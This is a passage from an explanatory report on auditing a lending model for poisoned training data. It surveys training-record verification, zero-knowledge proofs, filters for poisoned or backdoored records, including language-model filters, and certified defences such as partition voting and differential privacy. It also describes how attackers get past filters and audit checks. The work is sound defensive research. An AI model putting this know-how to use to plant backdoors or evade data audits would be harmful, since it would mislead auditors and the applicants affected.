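That comparison ties the deployed model to the end of a training run, but the lender could have trained on one set of files and logged another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for a trainer to show an auditor which data produced a model. The trainer hands over a transcript containing the data, the training program with its settings, and checkpoints saved during training.

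Repeating the entire training run to compare the final weights takes too much computation for a large model. The weights also won't match exactly. Computers round as they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. Choi and colleagues therefore have the auditor retrain only selected segments between checkpoints, and accept a segment if the new weights are close enough to the reported ones.

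A dishonest trainer could also train on poisoned data and then invent a clean history that leads to the same weights. The trainer might claim that training started from "random" weights that were already close to the finished ones, or design records that push the weights in the right direction at a particular step. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the records, from the dataset itself:

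s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the records, and r is a number the trainer picks to allow more than one experiment on the same data. Changing one character in one record changes s, which gives different starting weights and a completely different order of records. A trainer who invents a record can't know in advance when training will reach it or what the weights will be at that point.

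The auditor then tests whether the checkpoints fit the declared order. A model briefly overfits to the records it has just trained on, meaning that it does unusually well on them. For a record d and a checkpoint with weights W, the auditor calculates

overfitting = average loss on held-out records − loss on d

The model's memory of a record should jump at the first checkpoint after it trained on that record, then fade. Choi and colleagues confirmed this pattern on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 updates with a checkpoint every 1,000. Testing 1% of the records adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. The checks exposed a transcript that joined two different runs and another with made-up checkpoints. They also distinguished an honest segment from one in which the trainer had secretly skipped 5% of the data.

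These checks are much weaker against an undeclared addition, which is what an auditor of poisoning most wants to find. The overfitting test can only score records the auditor has, and the trainer has hidden the added ones. When Choi and colleagues added computer code amounting to 5% of one segment, the test showed nothing unusual. The weights did move further than normal in that segment, and retraining it confirmed that something was wrong. But 5% of a segment was about 25 million tokens, roughly 60 times as much text as 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest experiment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments and can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

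They also warn that the overfitting test may need adjusting for models trained with many passes over a small dataset. A lender with 12,000 files probably trains its model this way.

### Recording every update

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) criticise the overfitting test on the same grounds. A model may have trained on every declared record in the right order and also on undeclared poison. In their experiments, Choi and colleagues' method did not reliably detect added data. Liu and Sharma instead propose recording the whole training run as it happens and repeating a random sample of the updates.

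1. At the start, the system records hashes of the starting weights and of the training program.
2. Before each update, it records a fingerprint of the current weights and hashes of the batch of records that the program is about to use. It also hashes the optimiser state, which is the set of running figures that many training programs keep alongside the weights.
3. After the update, it records the new weights and optimiser state in the same way. These entries must agree with the ones it makes before the next update, so the trainer can't quietly edit the weights in between.
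4. It derives a random number from the entries so far and a secret. For about 1% of updates, this number triggers a replay, in which the system restores the earlier state, runs the declared program on the declared batch and compares the result with the recorded one. The trainer has already committed to a result before finding out whether a replay will follow.
5. It signs the entry, adds it to an append-only chain and moves on to a new signing key. Each key works only once, which makes it harder to go back and sign a different history.

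Recording billions of weights in full at every update would be far too slow, so the system multiplies each grid of weights θ by a fixed grid Q with far fewer columns and hashes the product θQ. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to the weights that leaves this product the same almost certainly has to alter many weights at once. Such a change is easier to catch by checking a sample of weights. They also tried to defeat the fingerprint by adjusting a 100-million-weight model so that its answers on chosen passages changed but its fingerprint did not. The system detected every altered model they report.

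The replays catch a cheating trainer only if they land on a false update. If the trainer cheats in k updates and the system replays each update with probability p, the chance that at least one replay lands on a false update is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1%, the chance of detection is 63% for 100 false updates and 95% for 300. Liu and Sharma report almost certain detection of attacks as large as those earlier research had found effective, when the poison is spread evenly over training. But for a single false update, the chance is only 1%.

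Some targeted poisoning attacks need just one record. If the lender's program makes ten passes over the data, one undeclared record affects ten updates, and replaying 1% of all updates would expose it less than 10% of the time. Replaying 30% would raise the chance to 97%. For a model as small as a typical credit score, the auditor might as well replay every update, which takes about as long as the original training.

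An auditor can also use the hashes to check whether the training data included a particular passage. The system hashes every run of L consecutive tokens, where L is chosen in advance. The auditor hashes passages of that length from a document and searches the record for them. A match shows that the passage was in the training data (an inclusion query), while a search without a match supports a claim that the trainer left it out (an exclusion query). If the trainer publishes only the weights, Liu and Sharma's guarantee covers undeclared additions but not false claims that something was left out. The auditor needs the exact wording, because a paraphrase of a poisoned document has different hashes.

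Training a language model with 2.02 billion weights, split across two graphics processors, took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. This overhead is low enough for real use, but the result depends on several assumptions.

The recording program runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma obfuscate it, scrambling the code so that the trainer should not be able to extract its secrets or change it without invalidating the record. They describe the reliance on obfuscation as an engineering assumption, and it is a strong one if the trainer is the suspect. Their formal proof instead assumes a cryptographic guarantee that the program ran correctly, and providing that guarantee would slow the system down.

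The verifier also needs starting weights it can trust. If a publisher hid a backdoor in a model before the lender downloaded it, a valid record of the later training would not reveal it. Liu and Sharma also limit the length of the training program, because a trainer could otherwise hide data inside it. A loan file is only a short list of numbers and might fit within that limit, so an auditor who suspects the trainer should read the program as well.

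### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a recording program. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a proof of training covers each update in full, showing that the trainer calculated it correctly from data and weights it had already committed to. A poisoned record therefore can't escape the check by falling outside a 1% sample. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the data and the model stay secret, but the training procedure does not.

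The time and storage a proof needs depend heavily on the model. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) cites a proof for logistic regression that took 72 seconds, including the training, and 350 megabytes for one pass over 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. That would be practical for a lender with 12,000 files and a simple credit score.

Training is much harder to prove for neural networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system took about 15 minutes per update for an image network called VGG-11. At that rate, a run of 18,000 updates, the number in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, would take about six months to prove. *zkDL* (2023), which claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, is much faster. Liu and Sharma cite a time of under a second per update for 10 million weights,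 but still consider such methods too slow for large models.

Fine-tuning with LoRA is more promising because most of the weights stay fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per update, or roughly five to nine hours for 1,000 updates. The paper also includes several unrelated paragraphs about Wi-Fi sensing, so it would be wise to wait for someone else to reproduce the figures.

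Liang and colleagues' own method is fast because it proves only how well the finished model did on some test texts. The trainer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the texts, and then produces the proof. This stops the trainer from substituting a better model for the test, but it gives no evidence about the training data.

| Method | What it shows about the training data | Reported cost |
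|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The model trained on most of the declared data; small additions can escape | 1.3% of the training cost, plus any retraining |
| Liu and Sharma | No undeclared data in a random sample of updates | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory, at 2.02 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof, logistic regression | Every update used the committed data | 72 seconds for one pass over 262,144 records |
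| Zero-knowledge proof, VGG-11 | Every update used the committed data | About 15 minutes per update |
| Zero-knowledge proof, LoRA | Every update used the committed data | 17–31 seconds per update |
| Liang and colleagues | Nothing; it proves a test result | 41–59 seconds for the main calculations, at 1.1–1.5 billion weights |

Keeping the data secret may suit a lender, but an auditor looking for poison usually needs to examine it. Allen and colleagues describe a possible compromise called ZkAudit. The lender first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights. An auditor can then request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, along with a proof that the lender did it correctly. This works best when the auditor already knows what to ask, such as how many files closely resemble the applicant's but carry the opposite outcome.

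### What an auditor of one decision gains

Most of this evidence has to exist before the complaint arrives. If the lender kept no hashes when it trained the model, hashing the files now can't show whether they changed between training and today. The auditor may still be able to retrain a small model from the surviving files and check whether its weights or decision match the original's. A match would be good evidence that these are the original training files, but a mismatch could just mean that the lender lost the random seed or updated its software.

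If the records exist, the auditor can list everyone who could have poisoned the data: the 300 brokers, the people who run the payment system, the employees who cleaned the files, and the publisher of any downloaded starting model. Signatures also show which files, at most 120, came from the three brokers the auditor can't vouch for. That makes the earlier poison budget more reliable, as long as nobody opened several accounts.

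Evidence that the model trained on exactly these 12,000 files also makes them worth searching. An auditor who lacked it and found nothing could not rule out another file that the lender never handed over, and might be searching the wrong set when trying to trace the refusal to particular records. Once the auditor has that evidence, a poisoned record that caused the refusal must be in the folder, unless the attacker tampered with the starting weights or the training program. The auditor can examine the 120 doubtful files first and then the rest.

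## Screening the training data for poisoned records

Once the lender has shown that its model trained on these 12,000 files, someone has to check them for poison. Reading every file is slow, and a clean-label record would look normal anyway. Researchers have therefore written filters, programs that compare training records and flag suspicious ones. Each filter checks for one kind of trace and can miss an attack that leaves a different one.

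### Neighbours with a different label

A poisoned record may have a label that differs from the labels of similar records. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) use this to screen training data in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. They find each record's k nearest neighbours in feature space and remove the record unless its label is the most common one among those neighbours.

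If the feature-collision picture that looks like a dog but lies among the fish is the only poisoned picture, and k is 5, its neighbours will probably all be fish. They will then outvote the label "dog", and the filter will remove the picture. If the attacker added 50 such pictures, some of its neighbours will be poisoned too. With k at 101, however, at most 49 can be, and the remaining neighbours will outvote them if they are fish. The filter removes the poisoned pictures whenever k is more than twice their number and enough genuine fish lie nearby. The defender doesn't need to know which fish is the target.

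In tests on CIFAR-10, Peri and colleagues stopped every attack by removing suspect images from the training data. They removed 799 of the 800 images poisoned by feature collision, along with 0.6% of the clean ones. For the Convex Polytope attack, they removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones.

The vote can fail if the poisoned records outnumber the genuine records in the target's class. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which introduced the attack of that name, reports that most of the poisoned records go undetected in that case. Stopping the attack completely required a k above 150, and the filter discarded more than 70 records, 45 of them clean. Peri and colleagues recommend copying the records in small classes until all classes are the same size.

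Loan files are harder to filter this way because borrowers who default can look very much like borrowers who repay, whereas fish mostly lie near other fish. If 10% of every kind of borrower defaults, nearly every defaulted file will have mostly repaid neighbours, and the filter will delete nearly all the defaults. A model trained on the remaining files would approve almost everyone. The neighbours' vote alone is therefore not a good enough reason to delete a loan file.

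### Groups of records with a trigger

Two older filters look for backdoors, where many poisoned records share a trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume that the trigger shifts these records in one direction in feature space. They train a network on the suspect data, take all the records with one label and find the direction v in which their features vary most. Each record then gets a score:

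score(x) = ((f(x) − m)·v)²

Here f(x) is the record's position in feature space and m is the average position of records with the same label. The filter removes the highest-scoring records, and then the lender retrains the model.

With 250 poisoned pictures added to a class of 5,000, the filter missed between 0 and 57 of them. The backdoor's success rate fell to within about one percentage point of the rate for a clean network. But the user has to guess the largest plausible number of poisoned records, and the filter removes one and a half times that number from every label. With ten labels and a guess of 250, it would remove 3,750 records, of which at most 250 would be poisoned.

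This trace is much weaker when there are only a few poisoned records. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter can separate the two groups if their averages are at least

σ√(6/ε)

apart, where ε is the poisoned share of the label and σ limits the spread within each group. That distance is about 11σ if 5% of the records are poisoned, but about 173σ for one record in 5,000. The filter may work at shorter distances, but the proof gives little comfort to somebody worried about a single record.

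Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for two separate groups of records within a label. They reason that the network recognises genuine records by their ordinary features and poisoned ones partly by the trigger. Their filter divides each label's records into two clusters and tests whether one is suspicious, for instance by training a new model without it and checking whether that model predicts the removed records' labels. Detection was nearly perfect when 10% to 33% of a label's records were poisoned.

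The program always produces two clusters, even from clean data, and clean classes can split as unevenly as 70 to 30. A single poisoned record would probably end up in a cluster with hundreds of genuine ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that the clusters separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

### Isolated gradients and shifts at every layer

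A record can also stand out by its gradient. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, argue that a successful poisoned picture has a gradient unlike those of the rest of its class and of the other poisoned pictures, because each poisoned picture started from a different base picture. Their filter, EPIC, trains the model briefly, then picks representative records in each class. It assigns every record to the representative with the most similar gradient, drops any representative with no other records assigned to it, and repeats this as training continues.

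In tests against gradient matching on networks trained from random weights, EPIC cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 2.3% when representatives made up 10% of the data, while clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%. Raising the share to 30% cut the success rate to 0.7%, but accuracy dropped to 87.1%. In the same setup, the attack still succeeded 10% of the time against spectral signatures and 11% of the time against activation clustering.

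De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, look for a shift towards the target's class across the layers of a pre-trained network. They summarise each picture by the mean and variance of the numbers the network produces at many of these layers, and compare this summary with the average for each class. If the summary of a picture labelled "ship" is closest to the average for frogs, their filter removes the picture.

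They compared the four filters on a network whose final layer they retrained with 50 pictures per class. The table gives each attack's success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets. Without a filter, all these attacks succeeded, and a model trained on clean data was 89.5% accurate.

| Filter | Feature collision | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 16.0% (89.0%) | 95.6% (87.1%) | 48.2% (87.6%) |
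| Spectral signatures | 3.6% (84.0%) | 74.4% (65.1%) | 74.3% (64.7%) |
| EPIC, 10% representatives | 0% (72.7%) | 0% (73.9%) | 0% (73.0%) |
| De Gaspari and colleagues | 1.2% (89.4%) | 5.6% (89.4%) | 3.3% (89.4%) |

The poison budget was 14% of the data, or about 70 pictures, which is more than the 50 genuine pictures in the target's class. That probably explains much of why the nearest-neighbour filter failed. EPIC reduced accuracy little or not at all in its designers' fine-tuning tests, but those tests used all of CIFAR-10, so a lender with a few thousand files may lose more. De Gaspari and colleagues' filter did best overall, but it needs a suitable pre-trained network, and the comparison used only ships as the poisoned class and frogs as the targets.

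### Why most flagged records are innocent

Suppose that 50 of 50,000 training records are poisoned, and that a filter flags 90% of poisoned records and 1% of clean ones:

- poisoned records flagged: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- clean records flagged: 0.01 × 49,950 ≈ 500

Only about 8% of the flagged records are poisoned. The filter would still have flagged 500 records if nobody had attacked the data, so a list of flagged records is not evidence of an attack.

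The filter also misses five poisoned records. Shafahi and colleagues needed only one when they retrained the final layer of a network, so five may be enough. In other settings, the attack's success depends on which five remain. Yang and colleagues found that only about 8% of gradient-matching pictures were responsible for the attack's success when the network trained from random weights, compared with around 90% of poisoned pictures in fine-tuning.

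A developer who only wants a safer model can delete all 545 flagged records, about 1% of the data, without finding out which were poisoned. An auditor who wants to explain one refusal needs to narrow the list, and knowing where each record came from can help. In the lender's case, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate should wrongly flag about one of the 120 files from the three doubtful brokers. If it flags ten, those files deserve a close look, although the brokers may just have unusual clients. An attack that used only one record wouldn't noticeably raise the count.

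### Unusual records belong to unusual people

False alarms are unevenly distributed because a filter that removes isolated records is likely to remove some of the one-of-a-kind cases that Feldman described. The lender's files might include 60 from people who fish for a living and earn most of their income in three months. Deleting half of them would remove only 0.25% of the data and hardly change overall accuracy, but the next applicant who fishes for a living could get a worse decision.

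The nearest-neighbour filter is particularly unfair when most people in a group defaulted and a few repaid. It deletes the records of those who repaid, which are the best evidence that people in the group can be good borrowers.

A filter can also help an attacker by deleting genuine records that protect the target, like the duplicate row in Alparslan's experiments. A person with an unusual file may have only one or two such records in the training data.

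Adding a fairness method to a filter does not reliably solve this. *FR-Train* (2020) tested such combinations on criminal defendant records and census data, with 10% of the training data poisoned. Filtering first sometimes reduced accuracy and fairness. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes removing suspicious records from one subgroup at a time, then retraining the model and testing it on clean records after each removal. This can limit the damage, but the lender needs enough trustworthy records from each subgroup to notice the damage.

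An auditor should ask what share of each group the filter removed, and have someone read the flagged files before the lender deletes them.

### Filters for language models

For text, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, assume that a poisoned record pushes the weights in more directions than a clean one, because it has to teach both the normal task and the response to a trigger. They measure the strength of a record's gradient in its 16 strongest directions and convert these strengths into shares p₁ to p₁₆ that add up to 1. The score is

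H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

The score is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 directions contribute equally. The filter removes records with high scores.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on four question-and-answer datasets, with 10% of the records poisoned. The filter found every poisoned record in all 16 experiments, and none of the backdoors worked afterwards. But on one dataset, more than four in ten of the removed records were clean, which implies that the filter removed 8% to 10% of all clean records. At the same rates, if only one record in 1,000 were poisoned, it would delete 80 to 100 clean records for each poisoned one. An earlier filter, GraCeFul, missed about 11% of the poisoned records on that dataset but removed almost no clean ones, and the backdoors still failed.

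*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for pictures paired with text. The filter looks for phrases that recur across unrelated pictures, and for pairs whose picture resembles one group of records while the text resembles another. Across 19 attack setups, it removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned records and 5.4% of clean ones. It also removed clean records from collections that contained no poison, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that rare but harmless records can look extreme on their measures.

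A filter can do worse than chance if it looks for the wrong sign of poisoning. One common method flags text that a language model finds hard to predict, on the assumption that poisoned text is unusual. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found that this method caught between 0% and 2.8% of poisoned records at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Picking records at random would have caught 5%. The filter did worse because the poisoned text was easier to predict than the clean text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three detectors of unusual text and a language model that judged each record's quality, and most versions found no poison.

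Some newer filters check how a record affects the model as well as how it reads. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, combine influence scores with checks for problems such as factual errors and toxic language in summaries. They report that 85% to 92% of the records they flagged were poisoned, though poison made up at least 2.5% of their training data. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, screened 939,343 records for any that might make a model less safe, and removed a fifth of them. They were looking for ordinary data with harmful side effects, so their results don't show whether the method would find an attack on one person.

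Most of these tests used attacks that were not designed to avoid the filter. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) points out that if a filter learns what is normal from the suspect data, the attacker's records can shift that standard. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed that attackers who plan for common filters can get past them. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, reported an attack on language models that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

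## Training methods that guarantee an individual prediction

Instead of relying on filters, the lender could train its model so that a few poisoned records cannot change a decision, even if nobody finds them. Some training methods provide a certificate, a proof that one prediction would have been the same whatever an attacker did, within a stated limit on how much data they could poison.

### Voting by partition

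Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data among many small models and let them vote. The lender could do this in three steps:

1. It hashes each loan file, including its outcome, and uses the hash to assign the file to one of 250 partitions. With 12,000 files, each partition gets about 48.
2. It trains a separate model on each partition.
3. Every model reads the new application and votes to approve or refuse it. The majority wins, and a tie counts as approval.

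Suppose 150 models vote to approve an applicant and 100 vote to refuse. Each training file sits in only one partition, so adding or removing a file affects only one model. At worst, that model switches from approval to refusal, and the lead of 50 votes shrinks by two. After 25 such changes the vote is 125 to 125, and the tie still goes to approval. No 25 insertions or removals can therefore change the result, though 26 might. The general formula is

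certified changes = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If a tie goes to the runner-up, the lead counts as one vote smaller, so a refusal that wins by 150 votes to 100 is certified to withstand 24 changes.

The proof doesn't depend on what the added files contain, so it also covers clean-label poisoning. It holds even when the lender has only the poisoned data. If the attacker made 25 changes or fewer, the clean files differ from the lender's files by at most 25 changes, so models trained on the clean files would also have approved the applicant.

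The hash keeps the other files in their partitions when one is added. If the lender instead assigned files to partitions in rotation, one extra file near the start would move every later file to a different partition and could change all 250 models. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the records in each partition and fix the random seed.

Altering an existing file counts as two changes. The altered file has a new hash and will probably land in a different partition, so one model loses a file and another gains one. Both votes may switch, so a certificate for 25 changes covers only 12 alterations. An attacker who can change outcomes but not applications is easier to defend against. If the lender assigns files to partitions by the application alone, a file with a changed outcome stays in its partition and affects only one model. Levine and Feizi's version for this case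 also lets every model learn from all the inputs without their labels.

### Counting suppliers instead of records

The three brokers the auditor can't vouch for may have supplied 120 files. Even if they only added files, a hash could put each one in a different partition, and the lender would then need a vote of at least 245 to 5 to certify an approval.

The lender could instead keep each broker's files together in one partition. A dishonest broker then affects only one model, so the three brokers can change at most three votes. If the vote is again 150 to 100, the certificate covers any 25 brokers, far more than the auditor needs.

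Hashing the names of only 300 brokers would leave about 75 of the 250 partitions empty, so the lender would do better with a fixed list that assigns one or two brokers to each partition. The list must not move existing brokers when a new one joins. Each model would also learn from the clients of only one or two brokers, which could make the vote closer and less accurate. An attacker who can open 26 fake accounts, each in a different partition, would control more suppliers than the certificate covers.

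### The cost in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested their method on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or removals for which at least half of the test images were correctly classified and certified.

| Data | Partitions | Images per partition | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the images |
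|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that models trained on 20 pictures each reached 93% accuracy by voting, though individually they were right only half the time. CIFAR-10 is much harder, and the best vote was 70% accurate, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network trained on the full dataset. Adding partitions raises the largest possible certificate, which is half the number of models, but leaves each model with less training data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 partitions to 250 lowered both accuracy and the typical certificate.

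A certificate for nine changes would cover the single poisoned picture in Shafahi and colleagues' dog-and-fish experiment, but not the 500 altered pictures that Geiping and colleagues used for gradient matching, which count as 1,000 changes.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, get somewhat larger certificates from the same data. They cut the data into smaller pieces and give each piece to several models, so the models' training sets overlap. A poisoned record now reaches several models, but some of them may already vote the way the attacker wants, so poisoning those gains the attacker nothing. The original proof has to treat every poisoned record as taking a vote from the winner. On CIFAR-10, the share of pictures certified against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. The largest gains, each of which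 took 32 times as many models, were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs. Clean accuracy stayed about the same.

Levine and Feizi's proof also assumes that one record is enough to switch a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops this assumption for attacks that change only labels, and describes how to calculate the number of changed labels each model can withstand. If the individual models are robust, a few large partitions can then give better guarantees than many small ones. However, the calculation works only for sufficiently wide neural networks.

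Training many models can take less time than training one if each is small enough. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and made each model narrower as the number of models grew. Training 16 small models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model, but making predictions took six to eight times as long.

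The amount of data is a harder limit. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the number of partitions by dividing the number of records in the dataset by the number a model needs to learn the task. If the lender's model needs 1,000 files, 12,000 files will support about 12 models, and even a unanimous vote would certify at most six changes. A simple credit score that needs fewer files could support more partitions, so it may be easier to certify than a neural network.

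### Certificates for language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) certifies models with about 1, 2 and 4 billion weights, which appear to be the largest models with certificates of this kind as of 2026. The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. Every model in the vote starts from the same pre-trained weights, so a backdoor in those weights could affect every vote.

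In their largest vote, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with 1 billion weights, each on 100 examples, to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have needed to make at least 249 changes to the 50,000 examples to get a different tool chosen. That is almost the maximum for 500 voters. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although enough processors working in parallel would remove the delay.

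Longer answers are much harder to certify because every token depends on the ones before it. Ghitu and Wicker also trained groups of 20 voting models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The best voting method guaranteed about eight tokens on average against one change to the data, and about one token against nine changes. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, did no better than the smaller ones against a single change.

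It takes fewer poisoned records to change an answer than to force a particular one. Suppose the lender's 250 models can also refer an application to a loan officer, and they cast 120 votes to approve, 110 to refer and 20 to refuse. Six changes could turn the approval into a referral. But an attacker who wants a refusal has to overtake both of the other options, which takes at least 64 changes:

- votes to refuse: 20 + 64 = 84
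- votes left for the other two options: 230 − 64 = 166, or 83 each

Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates this second number. It suits an auditor worried about one specific outcome, but when the only possible outcomes are approval and refusal, the two numbers are the same.

Voting can also help against attacks too large for any certificate to cover. A vote among twenty models can guarantee a prediction against at most nine changes to the training data, but when Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, voting cut the attack's highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. That result applies only to the attack they tried.

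### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. It was originally meant to stop a model from revealing personal data, but the same limit applies to a poisoned record. The usual method, DP-SGD, shortens any record's gradient that exceeds a fixed length and adds random noise at every training step.

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For any set S of possible trained models,

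Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

The probabilities come from the random noise. A smaller ε means a stricter limit, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) applies this limit to an attacker who changes k records. Each changed record contributes a factor of e^ε, so k changes give a factor of e^(kε).

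Suppose S is the set of models that refuse a certain applicant, and training on clean data produces one of these in 1% of runs. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, one poisoned record can raise the chance of refusal to at most 2.7%. The limit is 20% for three records and 55% for four. With five, it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. To keep the chance of refusal below 50% against all 120 doubtful files, the lender would need an ε of about 0.03, which would require a great deal of noise. Alternatively, it could limit the total effect of each broker rather than each file, which would make k three. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) applies the same reasoning to a model's average confidence in one answer.

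This guarantee is weaker than a vote certificate in one respect, because it only limits how often training would go wrong. The applicant's prediction comes from a single trained model, and training could have gone wrong for that one. An auditor would have to train many models to estimate the probabilities.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, this way from the start, so its guarantee also covers the pretraining data. Its ε is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. That is a reasonable privacy guarantee, but it offers little proven protection against poisoning. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately, so the factor for one short document could reach e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. For 250 documents, the formula gives no meaningful guarantee. Private training also made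 the model less accurate. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size.

Private training can protect much better in practice than the proof guarantees. *Amulet* (2025) reports that 67 poisoned records planted a backdoor in a model with 3 billion weights, and that the backdoor worked 98.9% of the time. With private training at an ε of 1, it worked 2.0% of the time, and accuracy fell by at most 7.6 percentage points from 95.8%. The formula doesn't guarantee this result, because a factor of e⁶⁷ is far too large to give a useful bound. Other researchers have found private models more vulnerable than ordinary ones in some settings, so the auditor shouldn't treat one good result as a guarantee.

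An attacker may also alter the input when the model makes its decision, for example by slightly changing a passport photograph. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) provides a combined certificate against poisoned training data and altered inputs. The method adds random noise to the input and uses either partition voting or DP-SGD in training. So far the tests cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

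### Tracking every weight the attacker could reach

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows how to certify a single model without a vote or added noise. The method follows the normal training run and keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At each step, it computes the smallest and largest gradient that an attacker could have caused by tampering with up to n records in the current batch, and widens the limits accordingly. Every model the attacker could have produced lies within the final limits. If the lowest possible score for approval within those limits is higher than the highest possible score for refusal, no attack of that size could have changed the decision.

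The limits can become too wide to be useful. Suppose an attacker controls five files in a batch of 1,000, and the program restricts each file's slope for a given weight to between −1 and 1. Replacing those five files can shift the average slope by up to 5 × 2/1,000 = 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, this moves the weight by up to 0.001 at each step, and by up to 0.1 in either direction after 100 steps. The real limits widen faster, because a change in the weights also changes the slopes of the clean files. In batches of 100 files, the same five would have ten times the effect.

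Sosnin and colleagues therefore often had to use larger batches and fewer passes over the data than usual. Their certificates are weaker for deeper networks and for tasks with more than two classes. The method worked reasonably well when they fine-tuned the final layers of a small network to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning when fewer than about 600 labels in each batch of 6,000 were wrong. On MNIST, with an attacker who could only change labels, the method never did better than Levine and Feizi's vote, although that vote needed 3,000 models.

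This approach might suit a simple credit score, because loan decisions have two outcomes and a lender with 12,000 files could put all of them in every batch. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends it to other questions, such as whether deleting certain records could change a prediction. The limits always include some models that no real attacker could produce, so failing to certify a decision doesn't mean that an attack on it would have worked.

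### Stable but wrong

The certificates described so far prove that a decision is stable, but not that it is correct. A lender whose model refused everyone, for example, could certify every refusal against any amount of poisoning. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* that such a model meets the definition of certification that Gao and colleagues use.

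This matters most for unusual applicants. If the lender spreads the 60 files from people who fish for a living over 250 partitions, nearly 200 of the models will be trained without any such file. Those models may agree on a refusal only because none of them has learned how seasonal income works, and their agreement would give a bad decision a strong certificate.

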